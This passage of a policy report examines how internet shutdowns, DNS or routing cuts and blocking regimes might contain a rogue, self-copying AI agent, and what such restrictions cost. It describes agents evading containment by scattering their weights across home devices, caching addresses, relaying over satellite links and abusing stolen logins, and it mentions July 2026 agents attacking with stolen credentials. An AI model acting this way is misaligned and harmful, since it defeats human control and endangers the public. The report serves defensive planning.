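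Cutting off command neutralised Conficker because the infected machines could do little new without instructions, but this is the lesson I would be most careful about applying to an AI agent. A copy of an agent that has its own model can decide what to do next, so losing contact with other copies may only make it less coordinated. Copies that rely on another machine's GPU to run their model, as many of the adaptive worm's copies did, are an exception.

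The Conficker Working Group is encouraging evidence that companies and registries around the world can act together. But it took about two months to form, during which the botnet did very little, and it knew each day which domain names to block. Defenders facing a rogue agent might not have that much time or a list of what to block.

Clean-up may go better for large models than it did for Conficker, since owners of expensive GPU servers probably watch them more closely than most people watch an old home computer. That advantage would disappear if capable agents could run on cheap devices. Kimwolf already infects television boxes like those in Anthropic's tests, and owners who don't know about an infection have no reason to remove it.

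## Would an internet shutdown stop an agent that had already spread?

Defenders can't block or clean an agent's copies one at a time if they can't find the machines running them. The remaining network control is an internet shutdown, the deliberate disconnection of a region, a country or the whole network. Nobody has tried one against an AI agent, but governments have often disconnected their own populations, and researchers have measured the effects.

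### How Egypt and Iran disconnected

The bluntest method of shutting down the internet in a country is for its networks to withdraw their BGP routes. Withdrawing a route allows no exceptions, even for the government. Madory (2026), who analyses internet traffic at the network monitoring company Kentik, recalls in *From Stealth Blackout to Whitelisting* that Egypt became completely unreachable this way in January 2011.

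Iran has moved away from this method over several shutdowns:

| Shutdown | Method | Duration | What stayed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | Some routes withdrawn, other traffic discarded | About five days almost offline | The domestic network, for most people |
| September–October 2022 | Nightly cuts to mobile networks | About 100 hours over two weeks | Fixed lines |
| June 2025 | Heavy filtering at the national gateway | Between four days and two weeks, depending on the definition | The domestic network and selected users |
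| January 2026 | Nearly all traffic discarded at the gateway | About ten days, then a slow return | Almost nothing at first |
| February–May 2026 | The same | Nearly three months | The domestic network and selected users |

*A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran* (Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka, 2026) reports that the share of Iran's address blocks with a public route fell from 85 to 55 per cent in 2019. Internet providers disconnected in different ways and at very different times, according to *A Comparative Look at Internet Shutdowns in Iran* (2026) by IODA, a Georgia Tech project that monitors internet outages.

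By the war with Israel in June 2025, Iran's authorities could cut off internet access centrally without changing the routes. Filters at the gateway gave false DNS answers and allowed only certain protocols. Aceto, Persico and Pescapè (2026), in *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown*, report that international traffic fell by about 90 per cent, but millions of Iranians kept some access through circumvention tools.

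The next shutdown, on 8 January 2026 amid nationwide protests, closed that gap. Traffic began to fall at 16:30 UTC and had almost stopped by 18:45. This took two and a quarter hours even though Iran is unusually easy to cut off, because one state company carries most of its international traffic and the only other gateway mainly serves universities. A machine that kept a one-gigabit-per-second connection until the end could have sent a one-terabyte weights file abroad in that time.

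About 98 per cent of Iran's ordinary address space kept its routes throughout the shutdown. Madory explains that this lets the authorities reconnect chosen users while discarding everyone else's packets.

The second shutdown of 2026 began on 28 February, within hours of American and Israeli airstrikes, and ended on 26 May. Before the shutdowns, a commercial scanning service detected about 935,000 machines in Iran. In late March and early April it detected between 10,000 and 12,000, or roughly 1 per cent. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka also sent test packets from five cities abroad to one address in each of 4,417 Iranian blocks, and about 97 per cent never answered. This percentage overstates the shutdown's effect, because many of those addresses probably had no machine behind them, and only about a tenth answered even after connections returned. The timing of the recovery is more informative.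 Tests from all five cities showed it within the same 18 hours, which suggests that somebody lifted the block centrally.

### What stayed on, and what leaked

Iran has spent more than a decade building the National Information Network, a domestic network meant to keep government and other critical services running without the global internet. In principle, a bank in Tehran can keep processing payments while the country is offline. But in January's shutdown the domestic network went down too, and so did SIM cards that were supposed to be exempt, which the monitoring group Project Ainita took as a sign of haste. Filterwatch's *Wartime Digital Isolation* (2026) reports that the domestic network stayed up in the next shutdown.

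The exemptions also worked better the second time. Officials, state media figures and government allies used "white SIM cards" with unfiltered access. In April the government introduced "Internet Pro", which IODA's *From War to Sovereignty* (2026) describes as a service for state bodies and authorised businesses. Mobile operators sold it openly. By mid-April, exempted traffic was orders of magnitude higher than total traffic during January's blackout, according to Madory's *Iran's Internet Blackout* (2026). Iran's communications minister had acknowledged that about ten million people depend on the digital economy, so there was constant pressure to add exceptions. Madory's *Internet and Airstrikes* (2026) reports that some people shared their exempt connections and that the authorities cracked down on this.

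Ordinary circumvention tools did not work in January, because they all need a conventional internet connection. Some Iranians used satellite links instead. Civil rights groups had helped to smuggle in about 50,000 terminals for Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, since the protests of 2022. Starlink has no telecoms licence or permission to use radio spectrum in Iran. A United Nations radio board urged Norway, which shares responsibility for registering the system, to have it disabled in Iran, but the board cannot enforce this and Starlink kept operating.

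Iran also jammed the signals. Aceto and colleagues cite reports that up to 80 per cent of packets were lost in some areas at some times, while other areas had little trouble. Losses that high ruin a video call, but a short command can still get through if the sender keeps resending the lost packets. A four-kilobyte message fits into three packets. At 80 per cent loss, the sender needs about 15 transmissions on average to deliver all three.

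Other connections had never gone through the gateway. About 98 per cent of the observed routes to ArvanCloud, an Iranian cloud company, led to its equipment abroad. The video company SabaIdea had five of its fifteen address blocks on a foreign content delivery network, which Iran could not block from its gateway without disrupting that network's other customers. A machine that belongs to an Iranian company may therefore be outside Iran's reach, and so would any copy of an agent running on it.

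### What a blackout does to copies

A national shutdown separates the copies inside a country from those outside, but it doesn't switch off either group. Copies inside could still communicate over the domestic network and attack anything connected to it, including the banks and ministries it is meant to protect.

A shutdown would be much more effective against agents that depend on computers abroad. An agent whose model runs on a foreign server would stop when it lost contact with that server, and so would copies that use a GPU across the border. A shutdown would also make it hard to move model weights. At ten megabits per second, a plausible upload speed for a satellite terminal, a one-terabyte file would take about nine days to send.

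Coordination is harder to prevent. Iran had roughly one smuggled terminal for every 1,800 people. A government might tolerate that many, but a single terminal connected to the domestic network could relay messages for every copy of the agent on that network. Exempt accounts are a similar weakness. A person usually needs political favour or money to get one, but an agent may need only a stolen login, like those the July agents used at Hugging Face.

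Partial disruption may affect people more than software. In the first days of January, before the full shutdown, Iranians reported slow and unreliable connections in many cities. Traffic to Cloudflare that looked human fell to about 35 per cent of its earlier peak on 4 January, while the share from automated programs rose. Aceto and colleagues suggest that bad connections frustrated people but did little to stop programs. A national holiday on 2 January may account for some of the fall, but the pattern fits the earlier evidence about friction.

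### Could the United States switch off the internet?

A worldwide internet shutdown would avoid the problem of copies in other countries. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a RAND paper, Vermeer (2025) examines whether the United States could impose one alone and at short notice. Vermeer assumes that the AI has spread or soon will spread around the world, can survive without human maintainers and poses an imminent threat of catastrophe. The paper also covers nuclear electromagnetic pulses and AI tools that would hunt the agent, but only the shutdown is a network control.

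| Method | What the United States would have to control | What the agent could use instead | Vermeer's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | Nearly all of the largest backbone providers, at the same time | Smaller and private networks | Very difficult, perhaps feasible for a while |
| DNS | All 12 operators of the root name servers | Numerical addresses and stored records | More tractable, but perhaps little hindrance to a capable agent |
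| Physical links | Hundreds of exchange points and cables around the world | Private links, land routes and satellites | Infeasible today, and would slow traffic rather than stop it |

The routing option depends on Tier 1 networks, the backbone providers that can reach the whole internet by exchanging traffic with one another for free. If they all withdrew their routes at once, nearly the entire internet would become unreachable. They could instead reject every route their neighbours offered and ignore withdrawals, as happened by accident during a major outage in 2020. An attacker could also target the certificates behind BGPSec, a security extension that verifies routes, but few networks use BGPSec.

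For this to work, the American government would have to gain control of almost all these providers at once, including many foreign ones. The providers would have to act quickly, but monitoring systems might detect and automatically reverse the changes. The agent would also have to be unable to build useful routes through the remaining networks. Vermeer finds this last assumption especially doubtful. In the Code-Red simulations, small gaps in coverage let a fast worm keep spreading, which also gives reason to doubt it.

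Attacking DNS looks easier because only 12 organisations run the root name servers, which are at the top of the system and direct resolvers to the servers responsible for endings such as .com. There are 13 root servers, with nearly 2,000 copies around the world. Nine of the organisations are based in the United States and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, all friendly countries.

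If all 12 stopped answering, most lookups would still work at first because resolvers store earlier answers. Vermeer expects that most would fail after about a day, though lookups could keep working longer for administrators who have their own copy of the root file. The delay helps the agent more than it helps people, because a program could use that day to look up and save every address it expected to need, while few people know the numerical address of their bank. DNS exists mainly because people find names easier to remember than numbers, so losing it may be only a small problem for an agent.

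Cutting physical links is the most direct method but the least practical. More than 1,000 exchange points connect networks, and more than 600 undersea cables are active or planned. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, because it is so concentrated. But large companies also have private links and cables, satellites would remain, and an agent's commands would need only a tiny fraction of the internet's capacity.

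Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable against an agent that has spread worldwide, and that even a successful shutdown would only contain it. People would then have to find and remove the agent's copies without using the internet.

This is a strong case against an improvised shutdown by one country. It applies less to a prepared one, because the paper deliberately leaves out local measures, such as dividing networks into segments or cutting power to data centres, and any measure that would first require long negotiations. Vermeer thinks planning with other countries before a crisis could create more options. The paper also assumes an agent far more capable than those of July 2026, which could not run without OpenAI's own machines. A weaker agent might not have prepared for the loss of DNS.

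### Containment first, then removal

Gruetzemacher (2026), a Wichita State University researcher who peer-reviewed Vermeer's paper, considers the local and planned measures in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*. The paper distinguishes accidents from adversaries. In an accident, AI systems might interact too quickly for people to intervene. The suitable response is a circuit-breaker, like the rule that automatically halts share trading when prices fall too far. It acts without waiting for permission and is easy to reset. If the breaker fails, it should leave the system disconnected.

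An adversarial agent adapts, so the response should escalate, and each step should stay in place until someone has verified that the threat is gone. Gruetzemacher proposes three classes of measure:

- Class 0 covers extra monitoring and isolation of particular systems, up to a single data centre.
- Class 1 includes shutting down groups of data centres or cloud regions, dividing or disconnecting networks, and disabling autonomous robots.
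- Class 2 means shutting down critical infrastructure such as power, with catastrophic harm to the public, to prevent something worse.

A national internet shutdown is a Class 1 measure. A government should use a class of measure only when the incident threatens about as much damage as the measure would cause. Gruetzemacher warns that Class 1 measures assume the agent depends on infrastructure the authorities can control, and that this may be false if the agent has spread to home devices.

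The framework's most useful distinction is between containing an agent and neutralising it. If a government reconnects the network while copies remain, the government is roughly back where it started. An agent that expected a shutdown could split its weights among many home devices and leave behind a small program that monitored the news. When the program found reports that governments were lifting restrictions, it would reassemble the agent, which would now have information about how its first attempt had failed.

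This is a thought experiment, and the agent would first have to break into a great many devices. Storing it on them would not be difficult, because a one-terabyte file spread over 10,000 devices takes up 100 megabytes on each, about as much as a few dozen photographs. Running a large model on such devices is much harder, but the program could wait for better hardware to come back online. The Conficker worm was not designed to wait like this, yet it was still on nearly a million machines after six years.

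Defenders would also struggle to check what had come back online. After both of Iran's shutdowns in 2026, the scanning service reported about 3.4 million machines there, 3.6 times as many as before. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka found that nearly three million of them did not exist. Equipment at the national gateway was sending identical replies for their addresses, including addresses that no individual machine can have. Anyone using that scan to look for surviving copies of an agent would have had millions of false leads.

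Gruetzemacher suggests restarting systems in a restricted "safe mode" until someone has checked them. The surest alternatives are to replace the affected hardware or leave some of it disconnected indefinitely, but both become very expensive if home devices are involved. A program that searches for copies of the agent might help, but nobody has built one that could do this, and it might need nearly as much freedom as the agent itself.

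All this could take a long time, so Gruetzemacher wants governments to make society better able to withstand a shutdown, giving priority to food, then medicines and power. This is partly to make the threat of a shutdown credible. Leaders will hesitate to order a measure that could starve people, so a country that can survive a shutdown is more likely to use one when it needs to. An agent that can plan might take that into account and be less inclined to try to seize control.

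Iran's domestic network and the nightly curfews of 2022 made shutdowns less disruptive for the authorities, and Madory argues that this made shutdowns more attractive to them. Equipment that keeps government offices online while the public is disconnected creates the same problem. Backup food supplies create less of this problem because they help people in any disaster.

Gruetzemacher acknowledges that the framework has large gaps. It does not cover how to detect an incident or verify its cause, and it only briefly addresses how countries would coordinate. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) finds no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should lead to an emergency response. It also warns that containment may fail if an AI gains control of substantial resources before anyone detects it.

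### How quickly would a government decide?

RAND tested the decision in four exercises that began in spring 2025. The 50 participants included current and former American officials, though two-thirds were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. They played the president's senior national security advisers during a huge cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems, which had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. In the first round, they did not know who was behind the attack. In the second, set a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried it out and were spreading worldwide.

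*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants' choices depended heavily on whom they blamed. If China had attacked, they favoured a forceful response that would also deter it from moving against Taiwan, but if a rogue agent had attacked, they wanted China's rapid help to lock down networks. They could not easily do both, so wrongly blaming China in the first week might have driven away the country whose cooperation they needed most.

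They did find some measures worth taking no matter who was responsible, including isolating data centres that might be compromised and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure. But they were unsure which systems to unplug first, or whether a coordinated shutdown was even possible. They thought the government had little ability to switch off vulnerable machines, many of which belong to private companies or come from abroad. They also wanted to set up a confidential channel to China before any crisis.

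The exercises lasted two hours each and had no control group, so they are more useful for revealing missing plans than for predicting what a real government would do. The one-week delay before attribution was scripted rather than measured, but it is plausible because OpenAI took about eleven days to trace the July attack to its own agents.

### Who can order a disconnection?

In Iran, the state controls the main internet gateway, so the authorities can tell its operator to stop carrying traffic. Elsewhere, the power to order a shutdown usually comes from communications or emergency law and normally applies only within the country.

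In the United States, section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close wire communication facilities after proclaiming a state or threat of war. The president can also close radio facilities after proclaiming other kinds of national emergency. Congress wrote these provisions long before the public internet existed, and no president has used them to shut it down. A rogue agent with no state behind it might not count as a threat of war. In that case, the president could have clearer authority to close satellite and mobile links than the cables that carry most traffic.

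British law lets a minister order the regulator, Ofcom, to suspend or restrict a provider's service to protect public safety or national security. India's 2024 rules let the central and state governments suspend telecoms services for up to 15 days per order. Neither was written with AI in mind, but both can be used in more situations than the American power over wire communications.

None of these laws gives a government authority over another country's providers. The routing plan in Vermeer's paper would therefore require foreign companies to cooperate, or the United States to coerce them. Gruetzemacher similarly concludes that if an agent had copies in several countries, governments would have to work together or violate one another's sovereignty.

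Gruetzemacher's 2026 plan would change this in stages. Regulators would gain the power to order emergency shutdowns of AI systems across whole sectors, and countries would prepare to divide their networks. Governments would also negotiate procedures in advance for cutting links between countries. Gruetzemacher expects automatic circuit-breakers to be fairly easy to introduce because stock exchanges and power grids already have them. The escalating measures would be much harder to introduce because they need national-security authorisation. A power to shut down AI systems would also help only where the authorities knew which machines were running them.

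### Would the defenders go offline too?

The main objection to a shutdown is that it might hurt the defenders more than the agent. A copy of the agent that runs its own model can keep planning without a connection. The people trying to remove it need to compare evidence, distribute software fixes and agree on what to do next. The campaign against the Conficker worm depended on that kind of cooperation. In one of RAND's exercises, participants pointed out that a rogue agent might also have compromised the telephone network, so they would need a separate means of communication they could trust.

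The reply is that a government can plan a partial shutdown that keeps its defenders online. Iran's two shutdowns in 2026 are the closest test of this. The first, in January, was hurried and disabled even the connections that were supposed to survive. Seven weeks later Iran again cut off most of its 90 million people, but this time the domestic network and many exempt users stayed online. Preparation seems to have made the difference, although the January shutdown had also given the authorities full-scale practice.

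But the exemptions would have to be much narrower than Iran's. Cloud companies and AI developers would have a good case for staying connected, because defenders need their computers and expertise. But an agent is most likely to be running on those same companies' computers. On the day when the scanning service saw the fewest machines in Iran, three cloud, hosting and content delivery networks accounted for over 60 per cent of those still responding, though some of that equipment was probably abroad. A safer plan would give defenders a small network of their own, with separate machines and no route to the public internet, and exempt almost nothing else.

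Dividing a network into sections also works only if the agent has not yet reached most of them. Suppose a country can split its network into 20 equal sections, and an agent's copies are scattered among them at random. With *k* copies, the expected share of sections that contain none is

(1 − 1/20)ᵏ

With ten copies, about 60 per cent of the sections are clean, and defenders can keep those running normally while searching the rest. With 100 copies, fewer than 1 per cent are clean, so the division protects almost nothing, though it still slows the copies' communication. An agent that doubled every 29 hours, as the adaptive worm did in the lab, would go from ten copies to 100 in four days, which is less than the week that participants in RAND's exercises spent not knowing what had attacked them.

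## What do network restrictions cost everyone else?

A network control aimed at a rogue agent also affects everyone else on the network. Few people notice a firewall rule in one laboratory, but a national filter or a shutdown could do more damage than the agent would have. People have argued about this kind of damage for years in disputes over censorship, copyright and trade, and some have tried to measure it.

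### What people mean by a splinternet

"Splinternet" is a popular name for an internet divided into national or regional parts that no longer connect freely. *Internet Fragmentation*, a World Economic Forum paper by Drake, Cerf and Kleinwächter (2016), sorts the possible causes into three groups. Technical fragmentation comes from faults or incompatibilities in the infrastructure that stop machines from exchanging data reliably. Governmental fragmentation comes from policies that stop people from publishing or reaching information. Commercial fragmentation comes from business practices with a similar effect, such as a company's refusal to serve a particular country. Drake (2017) stressed that fragmentation is a matter of degree.

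Milton Mueller, a professor at Georgia Tech, thinks the word "fragmentation" is misleading. *States, Governance, and Internet Fragmentation*, Hill's review of Mueller's book on the subject, explains the main reason. A network becomes more useful as more people join it, so any part that breaks away loses most of its value and has a strong incentive to reconnect. Mueller thinks the real contest is over how far internet policy should follow national borders. An essay published by the Council on Foreign Relations calls the process of fitting policy to those borders "alignment". It includes filtering content to suit local law, storing data and routing traffic within the country, favouring local suppliers and treating cybersecurity as a matter of national security.

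Events up to 2026 mostly fit Mueller's argument that governments are aligning the internet with national borders rather than splitting it into technically separate networks. Iran reconnected after nearly three months, and Russia's mobile allowlist runs on the same protocols as the rest of the internet. But the distinction means little to someone in Russia who can open only approved services.

The three causes also overlap. Van der Sar reports in *Inside a French Piracy Blocklist* that Quad9, a public DNS resolver, announced in October 2026 that it would leave France. A Paris court had ordered it to block pirated tennis streams or pay a daily penalty. French users lost the service through a business decision made in response to a government order.

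The Internet Society (2026), a non-profit that promotes an open internet, objects to shutdowns on human rights grounds, arguing that they restrict expression, information and association, and can endanger people's health and safety. It cites a 2016 resolution in which the UN Human Rights Council condemned measures that violate human rights law by deliberately disrupting online information.

Governments answer that they have duties online as well as offline. EuroDIG's *Internet fragmentation and digital sovereignty* (2016), the record of a European panel, links the debate to privacy and to rules on where companies store personal data. Other governments cite security, exam cheating or copyright. Access Now (2026), a digital rights group, regards national security as a pretext for many shutdowns in Eastern Europe and Central Asia, including Russia's.

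A rogue agent could be a better reason than most of these. A two-week emergency disconnection would not create a splinternet either, because the country would presumably reconnect. But the equipment and legal powers it required would make alignment easier afterwards, whatever the government's original purpose.

### How much does a shutdown cost?

*Rising Repression Meets Global Resistance* (Rosson and Anthonio, 2026) counts 313 internet shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, up from 304 in 2024 and 289 in 2023. The Wire reports that 28 countries had shutdowns in 2016, the first year of the count. Armed conflict was the most common trigger in 2025, with 125 shutdowns.

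Two other organisations also estimate the economic loss. Top10VPN's *The Cost of Internet Shutdowns in 2025* comes from a website that reviews VPNs, and Internet Society's *Internet Shutdowns* is a running tracker. Their results are very far apart:

| | Shutdowns | Countries | Hours | Estimated loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access Now, 2025 | 313 | 52 | no total | no estimate |
| Top10VPN, 2025 | 212 | 28 | 120,095 | $19.7 billion |
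| Internet Society, January 2025 to January 2026 | 96 | 14 | 23,450 | $83 million over 12 months |

Part of the difference comes from what counts as one shutdown. For Russia in 2025, Access Now lists 19 and Top10VPN lists 57, while a Russian group that collects users' reports counted more than 600 local incidents in the summer alone. Top10VPN merged similar simultaneous outages. Access Now's conflict figures also include cases where somebody outside the country cut the connection, for example by bombing telecoms equipment.

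The cost estimates are harder to reconcile. Top10VPN confirms where and for how long each restriction applied, then uses a calculator built by the monitoring group NetBlocks. The calculator uses economic and internet-use statistics to estimate, in effect, the cost of each hour offline in a given country. Top10VPN applies it to blocked social media and severe throttling as well as to full blackouts. Russia accounts for $11.9 billion of the total, including $3.73 billion for a measure nicknamed the "16 KB Curtain", which let only about the first 16 kilobytes of many Western websites load. Top10VPN treated this measure as an outage of those sites and calls the $3.73 billion figure a high-level approximation.

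Without Russia, Top10VPN's total is $7.8 billion, still 94 times the Internet Society's. Top10VPN covers a wider range of restrictions and countries, which explains some of the gap, but the two organizations must also assign very different costs to an hour offline. Dividing each total by its hours gives about $164,000 an hour for Top10VPN and about $3,500 for the Internet Society.

A method that assigns a cost to every lost hour can overstate the damage, because a customer who can't buy a coat on Tuesday may buy it on Thursday. Top10VPN's one allowance for such adjustment is to stop counting a social media block after a year, because it assumes users have moved to other platforms. Hourly estimates also capture some losses poorly. Context, a news service, lists deterred investment and damage to tourism and education among the effects of shutdowns, and these can last well after the connection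 returns.

Top10VPN's figures work out to an average of $3.9 million per day of restriction. Most of those days involved one region, one app or a fairly poor country. No country with an economy like Germany's has disconnected its whole population, so any estimate of what that would cost is a guess.

### Football piracy in Spain and Italy

Unlike shutdowns, which are deliberately indiscriminate, anti-piracy blocking is supposed to be precise. Two democracies have recently tried to do it as quickly as an AI emergency might require.

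In December 2024 LaLiga, which runs Spain's professional football leagues, and a television company owned by Telefónica obtained a court order in Barcelona that requires internet providers to block the addresses of pirate streams during matches. In March 2025 LaLiga's president said that around 3,000 addresses were being blocked every weekend.

OONI's *Collateral Damage of IP-Based Blocking During LALIGA Football Streaming in Spain* measured the effects from January to June 2026. OONI, the Open Observatory of Network Interference, is a non-profit group whose volunteers run an app that tests for blocking. It used their test results to identify blocked addresses, then checked which of 9.2 million popular domain names used those addresses. The blocks affected 554,507 of the names, or about 6 per cent, at some point. During most matches, on several networks, blocking 4 to 20 addresses affected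 more than 400,000 names at once. The affected names included those of the Australian Senate, several branches of Amnesty International and an Italian court.

Almost every website now shares its IP address with others. Habib, Singanamalla and colleagues found in *On IP Addresses as Identifiers of Internet Users and Services* that fewer than 0.2 per cent of domain names have a conventional (IPv4) address to themselves, while some addresses serve millions.

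Some companies put far more websites behind each address than others do. In OONI's data, Cloudflare accounted for 90 per cent of the affected names but only 30 per cent of the blocked addresses. One address at Squarespace, which hosts websites for small businesses, had 18,592 names behind it. Amazon mostly gives each customer separate addresses, and its 4,286 blocked addresses in the main group carried fewer than three affected names each, though OONI probably undercounts such providers. A state could therefore block an agent on a rented Amazon server without much collateral damage. But if the agent relayed its messages through a site on Cloudflare, much as the July agents used ordinary public services, a block could disable thousands of unrelated sites.

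Blocking an agent on somebody's home device causes the same problem. Mobile and home internet providers often put hundreds or thousands of customers behind one address, so a website that blocked an address to stop one infected television box would also block the other customers who share it. Richter (2026), in *Detecting and Characterizing Massively Shared IP Addresses*, found that less than 2 per cent of active addresses send over 40 per cent of the traffic reaching a large content delivery network, and that such sharing is increasing.

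LaLiga disputes OONI's method, and Cloudflare, which has fought the blocks in court, partly sponsored the research (Van der Sar, *Spain's Constitutional Court Won't Hear Challenge to LaLiga's Piracy IP Blocks*). OONI's account of its limits suggests that it missed blocks more often than it reported ones that didn't exist, because it could detect only addresses that volunteers happened to test. As with the Chinese and Turkmen counts, many of the names probably get few local visitors. One Saturday in November 2026, the blocks also took down the customer support forum of Movistar, Telefónica's own internet provider (Van der Sar, *Movistar Blocks Its Own Support Forum Under LaLiga Anti-Piracy Order*).

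LaLiga says it needs the blocks to prevent losses of up to €700 million a year, while a critic compares them to knocking out a neighbourhood's electricity transformer to stop one illegal connection (Camiña, 2026, *¿Tienes problemas de conexión cuando hay partido?*).

Italy's system, Piracy Shield, is faster and less careful. Copyright holders enter an IP address or domain name on a platform, and providers have to block it within 30 minutes. Neither the regulator (AGCOM) nor the providers check the request first. Within a month of its launch in February 2024, the platform had blocked a Cloudflare address that served more than 40,000 websites. In October it blocked part of Google's network, and Google Drive stopped working in Italy for several hours.

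AGCOM does not publish the list of blocks. In *90th Minute*, Sommese, Sperotto and colleagues reconstructed most of it from a leaked file, which they checked against two public lookup pages. By June 2025 the platform had blocked 10,918 addresses, and 98.6 per cent of them were still blocked. They confirmed by hand that the blocks were affecting 510 live websites unrelated to streaming. That is far fewer than OONI's count for Spain, partly because these researchers inspected each working site and set aside hundreds they could not classify. Wrongly affected domains remained affected for about 320 days on average.

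Many of the victims never learned what had happened. A Portuguese hosting company noticed only that its email to Italian customers had stopped arriving. It asked its supplier for a new IP address without knowing that Italy had blocked the old one, which a pirate had presumably used earlier. The pirates adapted more easily. Of the 6,630 blocked domain names the researchers could track, 4,039 later pointed to at least one unblocked address. TorrentFreak's *Sports Piracy Damages Soar in Italy Despite ‘Piracy Shield’ Blocking Efforts* reports that estimated losses from piracy kept growing, though they might have grown faster without the blocks.

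Sommese and colleagues also warn that a hostile actor who gained access to the platform could order providers to block critical national services. That risk would be much greater in a system built to fight a rogue agent, because the July agents were good at finding and using other people's logins. An agent with a login to such a platform could get the country's own critical services blocked within half an hour.

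### If the barriers stayed

Permanent rules on data could cost far more than occasional shutdowns. Many governments restrict the transfer of data abroad or require companies to store it at home. *Economic Implications of Data Regulation* (2025), a modelling study by the OECD and the World Trade Organization, estimated that global GDP would fall by 4.5 per cent if every country fully restricted data flows, but rise by about 1.7 per cent if countries kept data moving under common safeguards.

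For a world economy of roughly $110 trillion a year, a 4.5 per cent loss is about $5 trillion a year, or $14 billion a day. At that rate, the world would lose as much in a day and a half as Top10VPN estimates it lost to shutdowns in all of 2025. The comparison is rough because the 4.5 per cent figure comes from a model and assumes full restriction everywhere, which is an extreme scenario. Still, it suggests that the largest economic danger of an emergency measure is that it might become permanent.

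The OECD and WTO also found that scrapping all data rules would do harm, because people and companies trade less when they don't trust what happens to their data. People and companies could lose trust in the internet in a similar way if rogue agents operated freely on it. The economic benefits of some controls may therefore exceed their costs even if no catastrophe happens.

### Speech, health care and security updates

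Some of the most serious harm does not appear in GDP. UNESCO, the UN's agency for education and culture, warned in January 2026 that governments were increasingly cutting internet access during protests, elections and crises (UN Geneva, 2026). Rosson and Anthonio found evidence of grave human rights abuses, such as killings or torture, in the same place and period as 70 of the 2025 shutdowns. This doesn't show that the shutdowns caused the abuses, but the shutdowns would have made them harder to report. While Iran was offline in early 2026, security forces were suppressing mass protests, and by 12 February a rights group had confirmed 7,002 deaths.

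Shutdowns also deprive people of warnings. In January 2025 Myanmar's military cut phone and internet services in the township of Tamu while bombing nearby towns. An aid worker said residents watched their phones and went to underground shelters whenever the signal disappeared, because they had learned that an airstrike often followed.

Harm to health care is plausible but less well documented. Turkmenistan's filter accidentally blocks several health authorities' websites. Italy's Piracy Shield blocked one of the two name servers that a telehealth charity's Italian website relied on, so a fault in the other would have taken the site offline. None of these studies counts patients who missed treatment.

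The damage to software distribution matters most for containing an agent. Spain's blocks affected a Turkish site that distributes the Debian operating system, the website of Linux Mint, another operating system, a registry of software for managing servers, and parts of Amazon's storage service, where many companies keep files for download. OONI recorded that these domain names were unreachable but did not establish that any particular computer missed an update. An adaptive agent breaks into machines through known flaws, and owners fix those flaws by downloading patches from this sort of site, so blocking shared addresses to stop the agent could leave more machines open to it.

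Some Italian blocks also hit companies that protect websites from floods of hostile traffic. A site that moved to one of these companies during an attack might withstand the attack but still become unreachable from Italy.

### Do emergency powers end with the emergency?

Critics of blocking often argue, with a good deal of evidence, that governments keep emergency powers long after the reason for them has gone. Access Now counted 75 shutdowns in 33 countries that continued from 2025 into 2026. The French blocklist of pirate tennis sites began with six domains in May 2026 and had 118 by late October. Nobody had removed any of them, including one that the American government had seized months earlier and two that TorrentFreak, a news site about piracy, had since bought.

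Blocking powers also spread to new targets. Italy built Piracy Shield for live sport, mainly football, and extended it to films and television in March 2025. It had already extended the blocking duty to VPN companies and DNS providers anywhere in the world. AGCOM fined Cloudflare €14.25 million for refusing to comply. A court in Rome upheld the fine in June 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Administrative court dismissed Cloudflare's appeal and confirmed EUR 14.25 million fine*. By then, Piracy Shield had disabled over 65,000 domain names and around 14,000 IP addresses, according to Neowin's *Italy hits Cloudflare with €14 million fine over Piracy Shield non-compliance*.

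*Tebas tiene coartada para seguir bloqueando internet durante el Mundial* (Bustos, 2026) describes how LaLiga kept its internet blocks in Spain going through the promotion play-offs after the main season ended. A Spanish court extended them to two VPN companies in February. On 27 November the Constitutional Court declined to hear a challenge from RootedCON, a cybersecurity association, without deciding whether the blocks were lawful.

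But restrictions do end. Most Spanish providers lift each block soon after the match ends. Algeria, which used to shut down the internet to prevent cheating in exams, appears not to have done so in 2025. Jordan restricted only messaging apps, for at most 90 minutes at a time and on a few phone masts near exam centres. A West African court ruled that a shutdown in Senegal had been unlawful, and Bangladesh's government moved to outlaw shutdowns. China dropped its rule against random-looking traffic after 16 months. The evidence that restrictions persist is also somewhat selective, because researchers and campaigners have little reason to study a block that ended on time.

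In these cases, the power to block seems to outlast any one use of it. Each Spanish block lasts for an evening, but the blocks return every weekend. Russia lifted its ban on Telegram in 2020, then used better equipment against the app in 2026. An emergency law written for a rogue agent might similarly lead to short restrictions and a permanent system for imposing them.

Individual restrictions might also last longer against an agent than against football pirates. A match has a clear end, but it may be impossible to tell when the last copy of an agent is gone, so an official who wants to keep a restriction can always say that a copy might remain. An expiry date that only a new vote can extend would help, as would a public list of blocked addresses. Italy has let owners of blocked addresses appeal since October 2024, but its list is secret, so they first have to guess that they are on it.

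### When would a restriction be worth it?

A simple rule makes the trade-off explicit. A restriction pays if

Δp × L > c × d

Here Δp is the amount by which the restriction lowers the probability of a catastrophe, *L* is the loss the catastrophe would cause, *c* is the restriction's cost per day and *d* is the number of days the restriction lasts. The value of *d* should be the duration the authorities expect, which may be longer than the one they announce.

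Take Top10VPN's average of $3.9 million a day for *c*. Assume that the restriction lasts 14 days and that the catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. The restriction then costs about $55 million, so it pays if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by more than

$55 million ÷ $1 trillion = 0.0055 per cent

or about one in 18,000. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Cost of the restriction | Smallest fall in probability that pays |
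|---|---|---|
| None | $55 million | 1 in 18,000 |
| It lasts 90 days | $354 million | 1 in 2,800 |
| The catastrophe costs $100 billion | $55 million | 1 in 1,800 |
| The Internet Society's hourly cost | $1.2 million | 1 in 840,000 |
| A $30 trillion economy loses a tenth of its output | $115 billion | 1 in 9 |

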